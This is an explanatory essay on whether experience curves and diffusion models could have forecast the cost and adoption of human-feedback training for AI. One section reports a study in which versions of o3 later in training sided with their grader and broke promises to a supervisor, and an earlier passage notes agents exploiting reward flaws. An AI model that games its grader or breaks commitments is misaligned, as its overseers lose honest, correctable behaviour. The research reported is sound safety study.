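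Replacing human feedback with a fixed formula would not have avoided the problem. Stiennon and colleagues also generated batches of summaries and kept the one that scored highest on either a reward model or ROUGE, the automatic measure of word overlap. As the batches grew, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from a model trained with human feedback. The reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time on the latter.

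The prediction that models would exploit automated checks was right, but it was never a good reason to prefer the alternatives available at the time, because a learned reward model fails later than a crude formula does. People can also delay the failure by labelling the newest outputs, which is one reason fresh labels are still in demand.

Learning from human feedback may get harder as models become more capable. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which more capable agents, across a range of environments, were more likely to exploit flaws in their rewards.

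### Models that side with their grader

A summariser can drift towards longer summaries without representing the reward model, because training reinforces whatever scores well. A model that has learned it is being graded could instead infer what the grader rewards and act on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

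To separate them, the researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI gave models false beliefs. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and fine-tuned two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

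The researchers set the grader's preference against the users' because, in early tests, models that learned what one authority wanted often inferred that the others wanted the same. Models told only the grader's preference might therefore have followed it to please their users. The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

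They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For most of their other comparisons, Højmark and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds:

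Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it, and p₂ is the rate when the grader favours the opposite. This measure avoids understating changes in rates already close to 0% or 100%. For broken promises, it is 0.75 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one, which means that believing the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late in training.

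The models showed the same tendency in trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, versions of o3 from later in training sided with the grader over users and leadership more often than earlier versions did. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the models had not simply become more responsive to anything in the documents.

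This evidence comes from one training run, mostly on coding tasks, and from intermediate versions that had not had safety training. As a side effect, fine-tuning on either set of documents made the early version break fewer promises, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. The grader was an automated program, so the experiment does not show that training on human comparisons has the same effect.

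A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader favours gets the maximum reward, so training has nothing to correct. More judgments of the same kind would not help, even if they were free and perfectly reliable. This counts against the old hope that enough feedback would teach a model what people want.

### How other forecasts about AI fared

People have often underestimated AI in recent years. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months.

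The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, which has seven problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to one of the seven. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

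Two of the reasons he gives for his own errors resemble the mistakes about human feedback. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether that would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also thought of progress as adding points to a test score when it was closer to multiplying the score. On that view, a model that goes from 2% to 4% has made the same size of gain as one that goes from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Someone who expects savings in human labour to add up, when they multiply, makes the same kind of error.

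But forecasters have not always underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in another survey were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%, and were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. These forecasts covered a single year, so errors from a wrong assumption about the trend had less time to build up. Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by that September.

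Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now. So the failure of many doubts about AI is no reason to discount them all. The forecasts that Todd found too slow were mainly about what models could do and how much revenue they would generate. The failed doubt about human feedback was similarly about whether a technique could be made to work. The doubts that held up were about whether people can recognise good work, and faster progress in AI is no reason to expect people to get better at that.

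## Would an experience curve have predicted the fall in cost?

In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that an aeroplane costs less to build the more of them a factory has built. This pattern, called the experience curve, is now a standard way to forecast what a technology will cost. In 2018 it would have been a poor guide to whether human feedback would get cheaper. A curve fitted to the early costs points upward, and a typical curve from other technologies gives too small a fall after 2020.

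### Cost and cumulative output

Wright's law is

cost = B × (cumulative output)^(−α)

where B is the cost of the first unit, cumulative output is the number of units made so far, and α sets how fast the cost falls. Doubling cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), so the fall per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−α). An α of 0.32 gives a learning rate of about 20%. If the 1,000th unit costs $100, the 2,000th costs $80 and the 4,000th costs $64.

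*Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a review in which the vast majority of learning rates lie between 5% and 40%. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have rates near zero, because they do not get much cheaper in the long run.

The main alternative is a steady fall over time, known as Moore's law after Gordon Moore's observation about computer chips:

cost = C × e^(−μt)

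Here t is time in years and μ is the yearly rate of decline. Under Wright's law, buyers can make a product cheaper sooner by ordering more of it, while under Moore's law they can only wait.

In most historical data the two are impossible to tell apart. Suppose cumulative output grows at a steady rate r from a starting level Z, so that it equals Z × e^(rt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = B × Z^(−α) × e^(−αrt)

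which is Moore's law with μ = αr. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Solar panels are a good example, with figures from Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* Cumulative output grew at a continuous rate of 31.8% a year, and α was 0.38. Multiplying the two gives a yearly decline of 12.1%, which is what a simple time trend also finds. Only a product whose output speeds up, stalls or drops can show which law is right.

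### Does output lower the cost, or does the cost raise output?

People buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so a fall in cost can cause the growth in output that seems to explain the fall. William Nordhaus built a simple model of this problem. Suppose a product's cost falls 5% a year for reasons unrelated to production experience. Each 1% fall in price raises demand by 1%, and demand also grows 5% a year regardless of price. Output then grows about 10% a year. An experience curve fitted to these figures would give an α of 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, a learning rate of 29%, although nobody has learned anything from production. The same could be true of human feedback if laboratories bought more judgments because judgments had become cheaper.

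Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided this problem by studying American military production in the 1940s. The military bought what the war required, largely regardless of cost, and its orders surged and then fell. Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why this rise and fall helps. Monthly output peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept declining.

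They separated the effect of experience from that of time in three sets of data. The time trend accounted for 33% of the fall in labour per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles, 60% of the fall in cost for 523 military products, and 54% of the fall in contract prices. With the time trend removed, the learning rates were about 14%, 4% and 7% respectively. Production experience lowered costs, but roughly half of the fall would have happened without it. Most of these factories were mass-producing fixed designs, so they were better suited to learning by repetition than a laboratory that keeps changing what it asks people to judge.

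### How well have such forecasts done?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six proposed laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They used hindcasts, which are forecasts from only the data available at some past date. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they left it out of the final comparison. Another, based on annual rather than cumulative output, did worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as the scale of production.

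Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so the data could not separate Wright's law from Moore's.

Lafond and his co-authors wanted to know how large an error a forecaster should expect. They used 51 products, many of them chemicals, with others from energy, computer hardware, consumer goods and food. Their model describes changes from one year to the next:

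change in log cost = −α × (change in log cumulative output) + random shock

A forecast starts from the latest known cost, and each year adds a new, permanent shock. The researchers estimated α from six years of data, which give five yearly changes, and then forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this for every six-year period the data allowed.

If output grows steadily, the expected squared error in the log of the cost is

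σ² × (τ + τ² / m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes behind the estimate. The first term comes from new shocks. The second comes from misjudging the slope, and it grows faster because a wrong slope takes the forecast further off every year. The table applies the formula to solar panels, for which σ was 0.145, with five yearly changes to learn from.

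| Years ahead | Typical error, in yearly shocks | Solar cost typically wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 4.3 |

The errors in the hindcasts were about as large as the theory predicted, once Lafond and colleagues allowed for shocks that partly carry over into the next year. That allowance raises the expected squared error by about 37% over long periods. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, and the two usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

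The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because the researchers applied Wright's law using the true figures for future output. They also included only technologies that had improved significantly, and most of the data came from earlier studies of experience curves. A product that became more expensive, as human comparisons did, would not have been in the sample.

Later tests suggest that forecasts go wrong when an industry changes. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019 with the actual costs. Statistical models were more accurate than expert opinion, but every method underestimated progress for almost every technology. The team thought the likely reason was structural change across the energy sector, caused by new policies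 and by social and market forces.

Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, found something similar in more than 4,400 rocket launches. The cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell 21% for each doubling of the total payload launched since 1960. But the rate was 17% during the Cold War and 44% after it, so a forecast based only on Cold War data would have greatly underestimated how fast the cost fell afterwards. Even a curve fitted to data up to 2015 tended to overestimate costs over the next ten years.

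Their data also show that the measured fall in cost depends heavily on what counts as the product. Within one family of rockets, costs fell only about 6% per doubling. Over the past three decades, most of the fall in average cost came from moving payloads to cheaper rockets. A forecaster who followed the price of one rocket would have missed most of the change, as would one who followed the price of one kind of label.

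### Parts that do not get cheaper

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, forecast each part of a cost separately. For solar power, the cost of panels and the other costs of building a solar farm have both fallen about 12% a year since 1990. For wind power, turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen at all. If that continues, wind power will never cost much less than $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap turbines become. They consider it an open question whether Wright's law or Moore's law is better once growth slows.

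Coal has the same effect on the cost of electricity. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) studied American power stations from 1882 to 2006. Construction costs fell until 1970, but the price of coal only fluctuated. Even if power stations became much cheaper, the price of coal would set a lower limit on the cost of electricity.

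Human time limits how far the cost of human feedback can fall, much as coal does for coal-fired electricity. Labellers' wages tend not to fall, and people do not read much faster with practice. In the earlier mix of AI and human labels, the model's part cost $600 and the human part $469. Suppose the model's part falls 20% per doubling and the human part stays the same. The first doubling cuts the total from $1,069 to $949, or 11%. After ten doublings, the next one saves only 2%, because almost all the remaining cost is human. A forecaster who measured the learning rate early and extended it would therefore overestimate later savings.

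### Running the hindcast

The simplest hindcast compares the 5,500 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for an Atari game in 2017 with the more than one million that Meta used for Llama 2 in 2023. That increase is about log₂(1,000,000 / 5,500) = 7.5 doublings. At a 20% learning rate, the cost would fall to 0.8^7.5, or about a fifth of its 2017 level. At 5% it would fall only to 68%, and at 40% it would fall to 2%. Both counts come from single projects, and nobody has published industry totals.

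The price per label did not fall to a fifth. A summary comparison in 2021 took about 30 times as long as an Atari comparison. The estimates of cost per useful judgment for 2017 and 2024 are so wide that the cost could have fallen 33-fold or risen 1,600-fold. That range includes a fall to a fifth, but it is too wide to show whether the forecast was right.

A forecaster could instead fit a curve to the early costs and extend it. The calculations below use the method of Lafond and his co-authors and assume that every labeller earns $15 an hour, so that changes in pay do not affect the result. Output is the running total of comparisons. Atari contributed 5,500 in 2017, styled text 5,000 in 2019, and Reddit summaries 64,832 in 2020, for a total of about 75,000. Llama 2 brings the total to nearly 1.1 million.

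We have only two data points for the price per label, because Ziegler and colleagues did not report how long their labels took in 2019. At $15 an hour, an Atari comparison cost 1.5 cents and a Reddit comparison about 46 cents. The price rose 31-fold over 3.8 doublings, or about 2.5-fold per doubling. If it had continued to rise at that rate, a comparison would have cost $15, an hour's pay, by the time of Llama 2. But Wu and colleagues measured 1.8 minutes for comparing summaries in 2021, and a human comparison cost about 67 cents in 2023.

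If each 2019 label took about a minute, the cost per useful judgment rose from 0.007 cents in 2017 to 0.37 cents in 2019 and 7 cents in 2020. An experience curve fitted to these three points rises 3.8-fold with each doubling of cumulative experience and predicts about $12 per scored output for ALMA in 2024. The highest estimate of ALMA's actual cost is 1.6 cents, so the forecast is at least 700 times too high. A simple time trend does even worse. The cost rose about tenfold a year from 2017 to 2020, and four more years at that rate would have brought it to roughly $700.

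No two experiments from 2017 to 2020 reached the same level on the same task, so a curve can't be fitted to the cost per result. The closest case is the simulated backflip, which needed 900 comparisons in 2017. That number had fallen 18-fold by 2021 because of a better learning algorithm. For practice at labelling backflips to produce the same fall at a 20% learning rate, experience would have had to double 13 times, which means people comparing about 7 million pairs of clips.

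| Measure | 2017 | 2020 | Forecast from the fitted curve | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per label | 1.5 cents | 46 cents | $15 | 45 cents in 2021, 67 cents in 2023 |
| Cost per useful judgment | 0.007 cents | 7 cents | $12 | 0.0006 to 1.6 cents in 2024 |
| Cost per result | – | – | None possible | 18-fold fall for a backflip by 2021 |

The fitted curve for the price per label would have correctly predicted that laboratories would later buy more expensive judgments, such as professionals' scoring guides. But it would have given the wrong answer about whether human feedback would become affordable for more kinds of training.

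A typical experience curve gives a better forecast if it starts in 2020 and leaves out the early rise. There are 3.8 doublings between the Reddit summaries and Llama 2, so a 20% learning rate predicts a 2.3-fold fall. The cost per useful judgment did fall, but by more than this. At equal wages, it fell at least sevenfold between the Reddit project and ALMA, which would require a learning rate of 40%, the top of the usual range. That minimum assumes that ALMA's judge was little better than chance. If the judge was as accurate as it was on the standard test, and each human rating took two minutes, the cost fell about 1,900-fold, which would require a learning rate of 86%.

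### Why the test is weak

The number of doublings depends heavily on what one counts. Counting all the games and robot tasks of 2017 gives about 44,000 comparisons, instead of 5,500 for one game. Reaching a million from 44,000 takes only 4.5 doublings, so a 20% learning rate cuts the cost to 37% of its starting level instead of a fifth. If the whole industry had collected 10 million comparisons by 2023, the count would have doubled 10.8 times from 5,500, and the forecast cost would be 9% of its starting level.

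Experience from before 2017 is another unknown. Lafond and colleagues estimate such missing experience by dividing output in the first recorded year by its yearly growth rate. Comparisons grew from 5,500 to a million in six years, so this gives about 4,000 earlier comparisons, too few to matter much. But eBay's users had also given 148,000 star ratings to translations, and the method has no rule for deciding whether those count as the same product. If they do, a million more comparisons is only about three doublings, and the cost falls by half.

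It may make more sense to count the outputs that reward models scored, since the cost in question is the cost per useful judgment. The main training runs described earlier scored about 5 million outputs from 2017 to 2020, and ALMA's judge scored 100 million more. The cumulative total therefore doubled 4.4 times, and a 20% learning rate gives a 2.7-fold fall in cost, which is still too small.

Worse, this way of counting would give a learning rate of 50% even if nobody had found a better way to do anything, because scoring twice as many outputs with the same labels automatically halves the cost per useful judgment. Some of the fall in cost between 2020 and 2024 came about this way.

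The product also changed. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that a unit can change over time, and mention that a modern transistor may perform very differently from an early one. But buyers want both for much the same job. Choosing between two-second clips serves a different purpose from choosing between summaries, and the switch from clips to summaries accounts for most of the rise in price between 2017 and 2020. For clips alone, the timings from 2017 and 2026 are too few to fit a trend.

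Pretraining and AI feedback did the most to reduce the human work, though neither made people faster at comparing two summaries. Both came from research outside labelling. OpenAI would have trained GPT-2 even if nobody had compared clips of Atari games, and the same line of research produced models good enough to take over many of the comparisons.

If the use of advances such as pretraining and AI feedback grows alongside cumulative labelling, their effect on cost appears in an experience curve as an effect of labelling. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer could separate the effect of experience from that of time in the wartime data because they had hundreds of products and output that rose and fell. Human feedback has only three data points, which are too few for the same analysis. Even with more data, a steady time trend would describe pretraining and AI feedback poorly, because each spread through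 the field within a few years.

### What could a careful forecaster have said in 2018?

In 2018 there was only one price for a comparison, which isn't enough to show a trend, so a forecaster would have had to borrow a learning rate from other technologies. Suppose they took 20% as the central value, treated the usual range of 5% to 40% as a 95% interval, and assumed yearly shocks as large as those for solar panels. If the number of comparisons rose from 5,500 to a million by 2023, their central forecast for the cost of a comparison that year would be 19% of the 2017 cost, with a 95% interval from 3% to about 120%.

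The interval is wide enough to include a small rise, but the actual change in the price per label falls outside it. Using the interval also requires assuming that human feedback would behave like products that people had chosen to study because they were getting cheaper.

*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert and colleagues, 2024) describes a better way to choose a learning rate for a new technology. Experts are poor at predicting costs, but they can judge how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each customer. The method turns those ratings into a range of learning rates, using the record of similar technologies. When Sievert and colleagues tested it on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

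Labelling a two-second clip is simple, but each new task needs its own instructions, and Christiano had already warned that feedback for one system may not suit the next. That much customisation suggests a low learning rate, as does the fact that the cost consists of a person's time and wage. The most defensible forecast in 2018 was that any one kind of comparison would cost about the same in five years, and that savings would have to come from needing fewer comparisons or doing more with each. A forecaster would have had no data on how fast that would happen.

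### And in 2021?

By late 2021 the forecaster had two figures for a similar task. Comparing Reddit summaries took about two minutes or longer in 2020, and comparing summaries of book passages took 1.8 minutes a year later. A forecast of no change would have been nearly right, since the estimated price in 2023 was 67 cents, up from about 46 cents in 2020. The two prices come from different methods, so the increase may not be real.

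The cost per useful judgment was much harder to forecast. Three points give only two changes, and estimating the slope uses up one of them, which leaves almost no data for estimating the size of the shocks. The error formula then gives a 95% interval that extends about 26 powers of ten on either side of the $12 forecast, so an honest forecaster would have discarded the curve.

If we again borrow a learning rate of 20%, with the same assumptions about its range and about yearly shocks, the central forecast is a 2.3-fold fall in cost from 2020 to 2024. The 95% interval runs from a 6.8-fold fall to a 25% rise. At equal wages, the smallest fall consistent with the estimates for ALMA is just over sevenfold, slightly outside the interval, and the likely fall is far outside it. The forecast also assumes the forecaster knew how many comparisons laboratories would collect, which nobody knew.

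The interval allows for ordinary shocks, but by 2021 the forecaster had good reason to allow for larger ones. Pretraining had already changed how much a label could achieve, and Christiano and his colleagues had discussed the possibility that models would one day make new labels unnecessary. A forecaster who took that seriously could have predicted that the cost would fall by perhaps a factor of two or three in the next few years if people went on making the comparisons, but that it could fall a hundredfold or more if models learned to make them. An experience curve for human labelling could not have been used to predict when that larger fall would happen.

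## Could such models have predicted how fast oversight techniques were adopted?

A forecaster in 2018 who knew what human feedback would cost in every later year still could not have predicted when developers would start releasing products trained with it. Adoption also depends on what the technique is worth to a developer and how much work it takes to start using it.

### From a cost to a decision

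A developer has a reason to adopt an oversight technique when

V > L + K

where V is the extra value of the resulting model, L is the cost of the judgments, and K is the cost of building the technique into existing training. Suppose K is $1 million and L falls from $500,000 to $50,000. A developer that expects $10 million of extra value adopts at either price, and one that expects $200,000 adopts at neither. The tenfold fall changes the decision only for developers that expect between $1.05 million and $1.5 million.

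A price that hardly matters to one developer can stop another from adopting a technique. Lambert recalls that doubts about RLHF lasted longest among groups building open models, which could not afford to spend $100,000 to $1 million on data. Companies with larger budgets had already committed to it.

Buyers can also wait. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compares several ways of predicting how many households will install solar panels. A model in which households consider only what panels are worth to them now was off by 43% on average, compared with 16% for a model in which they also weigh the option of waiting. AI developers have a similar reason to wait, because next year's pretrained model may need fewer labels.

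### The Bass model

The best-known model of adoption skips the individual decision and describes only how a product spreads. Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, published it in 1969. Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, apply it to electric cars in Germany. In their notation, the rate of adoption at time t is

f(t) = (p + q × F(t)) × (1 − F(t))

where F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people adopt without being influenced by others. The coefficient of imitation, q, sets how much that rate rises as more people adopt.

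Across many earlier products, p has averaged about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38. With those values, the remaining buyers adopt at a rate of 3% a year when the product is new. Once half of the eventual adopters have it, the rate is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year. Growth starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as buyers run out, which gives an S-shaped curve:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

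The number of adopters at time t is F(t) times the ceiling, which is the number of developers who will ever adopt the technique. The table shows two hypothetical techniques, with ceilings of 20 and 100 developers.

| Years since launch | Ceiling of 20 (p = 0.05, q = 0.8) | Ceiling of 100 (p = 0.01, q = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 32.3 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 94.5 |

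After two years, a forecaster would have seen about four adopters in either case and could not have told which technique would end up with five times as many users.

Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, proved that better statistical methods cannot remove this difficulty. If k developers out of an eventual m have adopted, the squared relative error of any unbiased estimate of m is at least of the order of m² / k³. For five adopters out of 100, that is 10,000 / 125, or 80. If we ignore the constant factor, the estimate would typically be off by √80, or about nine, times the true number. When adoption spreads mainly by imitation, forecasters cannot estimate the ceiling from the data until about two-thirds of the way to the peak in new adoptions. In the example with a ceiling of 100, the peak comes just before the end of year six, so the forecaster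 would have to wait about four years.

Estimates made too early also tend to set the ceiling on adoption too low. Van Den Bulte and Lilien note in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters so far. A forecaster who saw four developers using a technique would therefore tend to expect hardly any more. In the solar study, a Bass model missed by 47% because adoption had not yet taken the S-shape that the equation describes.

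Baek and colleagues point out that it helps to know the ceiling on adoption from outside the data, because the other parameters are much easier to learn. Maier and Scherer start from values for similar products and from expert opinion, then update them as sales come in. For oversight techniques, a forecaster could at least have listed the companies able to train large language models. But that list was changing too, and Anthropic, one of the main users of human feedback, did not exist in 2017.

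### Dates for five techniques

To test any prediction of adoption, we need to include both techniques that succeeded and techniques that spread slowly or not at all. If we looked only at successes, anything they had in common would seem to predict success.

The table below includes human comparisons, AI feedback and three techniques meant for work that is hard to judge. In step grading, a person or a model marks each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a reward model learns to predict the marks. With AI critiques, a model points out possible mistakes in an output and a human rater decides whether they are real. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

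"Several developers" means at least three. "Not checked" leaves open whether any developer has used the technique.

| Technique | First paper | First released product | Several developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | June 2017 for deep learning, 2011 for the general idea | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | July 2023 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta) |
| AI feedback on written principles | December 2022 | March 2023 (Claude), probably | Late 2023, counting open models |
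| Step grading | 2022 | Not checked | Not checked |
| AI critiques for human raters | 2022 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Debate | 2018 | Not checked | Not checked |

Even adoption times that look firm depend on the chosen start and end dates. ChatGPT, which was trained with human comparisons, came out five years and five months after the Atari paper, about three years after the first language-model paper in 2019, and about 11 years after the proposals of 2011. The end date could also be a few months earlier, because OpenAI published its work on InstructGPT in March 2022, though text-davinci-002, a model it offered that year, had learned by imitation.

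For AI feedback, it is uncertain whether the first Claude used the method. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) links that model to *Constitutional AI* because Anthropic published no other documentation for it. Anthropic directly credited the method in its report on Claude 2, released in July 2023, so the lag is three months if the first Claude used the method and seven if it did not. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as the first Claude, and had included some model-made comparisons in the training data for GPT-4's reward model to reduce invented facts. It did not say whether written principles guided those comparisons.

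AI critiques have reached products in other forms. During training, Claude criticises and rewrites its own answers. Lambert describes a more recent case, the software company Cursor's training of its Composer 2.5 coding model. A model checks the coding attempts against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one, and the coding model learns from the corrected version. In both cases the critique is used in training without a human rater.

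### What developers leave out

Chalkidis searched the published documentation of six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba for answers to ten questions, such as how many human comparisons the developer collected, who made them and how it used them. Most of the answers came from early reports. In its reports from GPT-4 onwards, OpenAI does not state how many comparisons it collected or who made them. For Google's Gemma models, six of the ten questions had no answer.

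Later reports focus on test scores and new abilities. OpenAI wrote that it had trained the GPT-5 models to follow its safety policies, but gave little detail about the human data used. Meta's report on Llama 3 says that most of the model's training data was model-generated, but this does not show how many of the judgments came from people.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, complained that developers rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously. Developers can therefore use a technique inside a reward model for years without outsiders knowing.

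Reduced disclosure makes the adoption of newer techniques look slower than that of older ones. OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF and named the earlier project whose methods it had used. A company that began using debate in 2025 might not have disclosed it. If no developer has used debate in a product, its adoption lag already exceeds eight years, but the lack of any mention in model reports is poor evidence that no developer has used it.

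### A borrowed curve against five companies

Human comparisons are the only technique with enough adoption dates to try the Bass model on. All five companies in Chalkidis's survey documented using them in a released model. OpenAI did so in 2022, Anthropic, Meta and Google in 2023, and Alibaba in 2024.

A forecaster in 2017 had no adoption data to fit a curve to, so they would have had to use the average values from other products. The table shows the resulting curve, which starts in June 2017 and assumes the forecaster knew the correct ceiling of five companies.

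| End of year | Forecast number of companies | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2021 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 5 |

The forecast is too high for five years and then too low. Starting the curve at ChatGPT's release, as a marketing researcher might for a new product, makes the forecast worse. The curve then predicts 0.2 companies by the end of 2023, when there were already four.

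The model reproduces the rise from one company to four in a year only if q is about 2.7, seven times the average for other products. Nobody could have estimated that from a single adopter. The ceiling of five also comes from hindsight, because the survey covers leading developers that describe this kind of training. It leaves out Mistral, whose reports give too little detail about their training. A sample chosen that way was likely to end close to full adoption.

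### The shock of ChatGPT

By the estimates used earlier for summaries, the price of a human comparison rose from about 45 cents in 2021 to 67 cents in 2023, so falling prices do not explain the jump in adoption in 2023. Adoption jumped because ChatGPT quickly drew a huge audience and competitors wanted chatbots of their own. Past labelling costs gave no sign of that event or its date.

By the end of 2022, DeepMind had used human feedback to train GopherCite, which supports its answers with citations, and Sparrow, a dialogue system. Anthropic had also been training assistants on human comparisons. Including OpenAI, at least three laboratories had working systems before or around the time ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT's release probably affected when competitors released products more than whether they used human feedback. Product dates reflect both decisions, so they exaggerate how suddenly the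 technique spread.

Christiano thought that even without ChatGPT, the public would soon have noticed how good language models had become, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months later. If he is right, a forecaster needed to predict only that some product, not necessarily ChatGPT, would make these models' abilities obvious, and roughly when. Oliver Habryka, who thought RLHF explained most of ChatGPT's success, had considered a large effect possible, but he still raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he saw how fast its audience had grown.

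One can add such a shock to a Bass model by raising p or q from a chosen month. The model would then fit the history well, but the month and the size of the increase would both come from the history the model was supposed to predict.

### Testing three predictors

The ratings in this table are rough judgments made in hindsight. "Commercial benefit" means the commercial benefit a developer could expect soon after adopting the technique.

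| Technique | Cost per useful judgment | Direct commercial benefit | Ease of adding to training | Time from paper to product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | High for text | None for Atari, high for chatbots | Low at first | 5 years 5 months |
| AI feedback | Low | High | High | 3 to 7 months |
| Step grading | High if people do it | High for mathematics and code | Medium | Not checked |
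| AI critiques for human raters | Depends on the time and errors they save | Indirect | Medium | Not checked |
| Debate | Unknown | Low until models outgrow their judges | Low | Not checked |

Of the two techniques whose adoption lags are known, the cheaper one was adopted faster. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgment costs $1 or more, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. Cheap AI labels also let groups with little money start preference training. In late 2023, the open models Zephyr and Tülu 2 were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a model.

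Large companies adopted human comparisons without waiting for them to get cheaper, and kept buying them after AI feedback became available. Low cost has not guaranteed adoption either. Researchers have released several models built specifically to judge other models' answers, including Prometheus and Auto-J, but few documented training methods use them because leading general-purpose models already judge well enough for most uses.

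**Commercial benefit** fits the long delay before human comparisons were widely used better than cost does. No one was buying Atari agents, and the technique spread quickly once companies were competing to sell chatbots. Commercial benefit also fits the case of debate, which would be most valuable on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Companies have little reason to pay for debate while customers mostly ask for things a person can check.

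The benefit of an oversight technique is hard to know in advance. Habryka recalled, though he warned that he might be misremembering, that before ChatGPT Christiano had doubted RLHF would have such a large commercial effect. In Habryka's account, Christiano reasoned that if a lack of RLHF were holding products back, more people focused on products would have been working on it. Christiano replied that he had always expected companies to adopt RLHF eventually, and that they would have done so when it mattered commercially, a forecast that may be right about the cause of adoption but doesn't give a date.

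A company already using human comparisons could add AI feedback quickly, because the rest of the training can stay the same. By contrast, OpenAI had to build much of the software for human comparisons while it was still developing GPT-2.

A technique like step grading can be easy to implement but require a lot of labeling work. A reward model for steps is trained in almost the same way as one that predicts whether the final answer is right, except that the labels come at the end of each step. If a solution has 12 steps and a person needs 20 seconds to grade each one, labeling it takes four minutes, while a program can check the final answer against an answer key almost instantly. Developers can avoid the human work by having a model continue from each step several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer, but this uses more computing.

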